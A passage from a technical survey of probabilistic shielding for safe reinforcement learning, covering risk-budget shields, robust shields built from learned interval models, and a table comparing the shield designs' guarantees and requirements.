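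In the five-state example, controller A can assign a budget of 1 to the left state and 0 to the right, and B can do the reverse. Controller C would need 1 for both, which the shield rejects at the start. The agent commits to its budgets before the branches divide, so this does not contradict the impossibility theorem. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best policy under an exact shield earns as much reward as the best safe policy without one.

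The one remaining requirement is that r(s₀) be at most λ. The taxiway aircraft cannot meet this if it runs indefinitely, because it is certain to fail eventually. For a run of fixed length, the designer can include the number of remaining steps in the state. Over four decisions, the smallest possible risk starting from the centreline is about 1.5%, so any limit above that would work.

The usual iterative method for calculating r approaches it from below and may stop too early. The shield would then accept budgets that are too small, and the agent could later have no action that meets them. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use an upper bound chosen so that, in every state, at least one action leads to next states whose bounds average no more than that state's own bound.

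In the experiments, the risk limits ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and the largest safety model had more than 100,000 states. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every task. It learned more slowly than an unshielded agent, especially when it had to cross a bridge over lava, where the shortest route was too dangerous. It earned more reward than agents trained with two standard methods for discouraging violations.

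### Budgets with a learned model

All the shields in this section so far require the probabilities that matter for safety to be known. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate an interval for each probability from samples and apply the budget rule to the worst probabilities in those intervals. They prove that an agent that has kept to its budgets so far can always continue to do so. If the intervals contain the true values, the total risk also stays within the limit.

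With few samples, the intervals are wide, and even the safest policy may appear too risky. In that case, no shield exists for the chosen limit. This happened in a slippery version of Pac-Man. The designer therefore learns of the lack of data before the run begins and can collect more samples or accept a higher limit.

In tests, a shield built from the most likely probabilities, without intervals, often earned more reward but frequently broke the limit at small and moderate sample sizes. The safety results come from only 15 episodes for each of three training runs, which is too few to confirm a failure rate of a few per cent. The case for the interval method therefore rests mainly on the proof.

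*ProSh* (2025) uses budgets without a known model. Its guarantees are only approximate, both for the total risk and for the agent's ability to always meet its current budget.

### The designs compared

In the table, a model means the transition probabilities relevant to safety, and all the guarantees assume that the model is correct.

| Design | Can it run out of actions? | Does it bound the total risk? | How much does it block? | What must it know? |
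|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute shield | Yes | Only with an assumption about stuck states or the fallback | Depends on the risk limit and lookahead | Model |
| Relative shield | No | No | Much in safe states, little in dangerous ones | Model |
| Optimistic shield | No | No | Never interferes with a safe controller | Model and past choices |
| Pessimistic shield | No | Yes | Nearly every risky choice in tests | Model and past choices |
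| Shield built from a log | No | Yes | Less as the log grows, if the agent repeats itself | Model, past choices and log |
| Verified threshold | No | Yes | As much as the target requires at a single threshold | Model, and the controller unless it assumes the worst |
| Declared budgets | No, if λ is at least r(s₀) | Yes | In principle, no safe policy | Model, and the agent's division of its budget |
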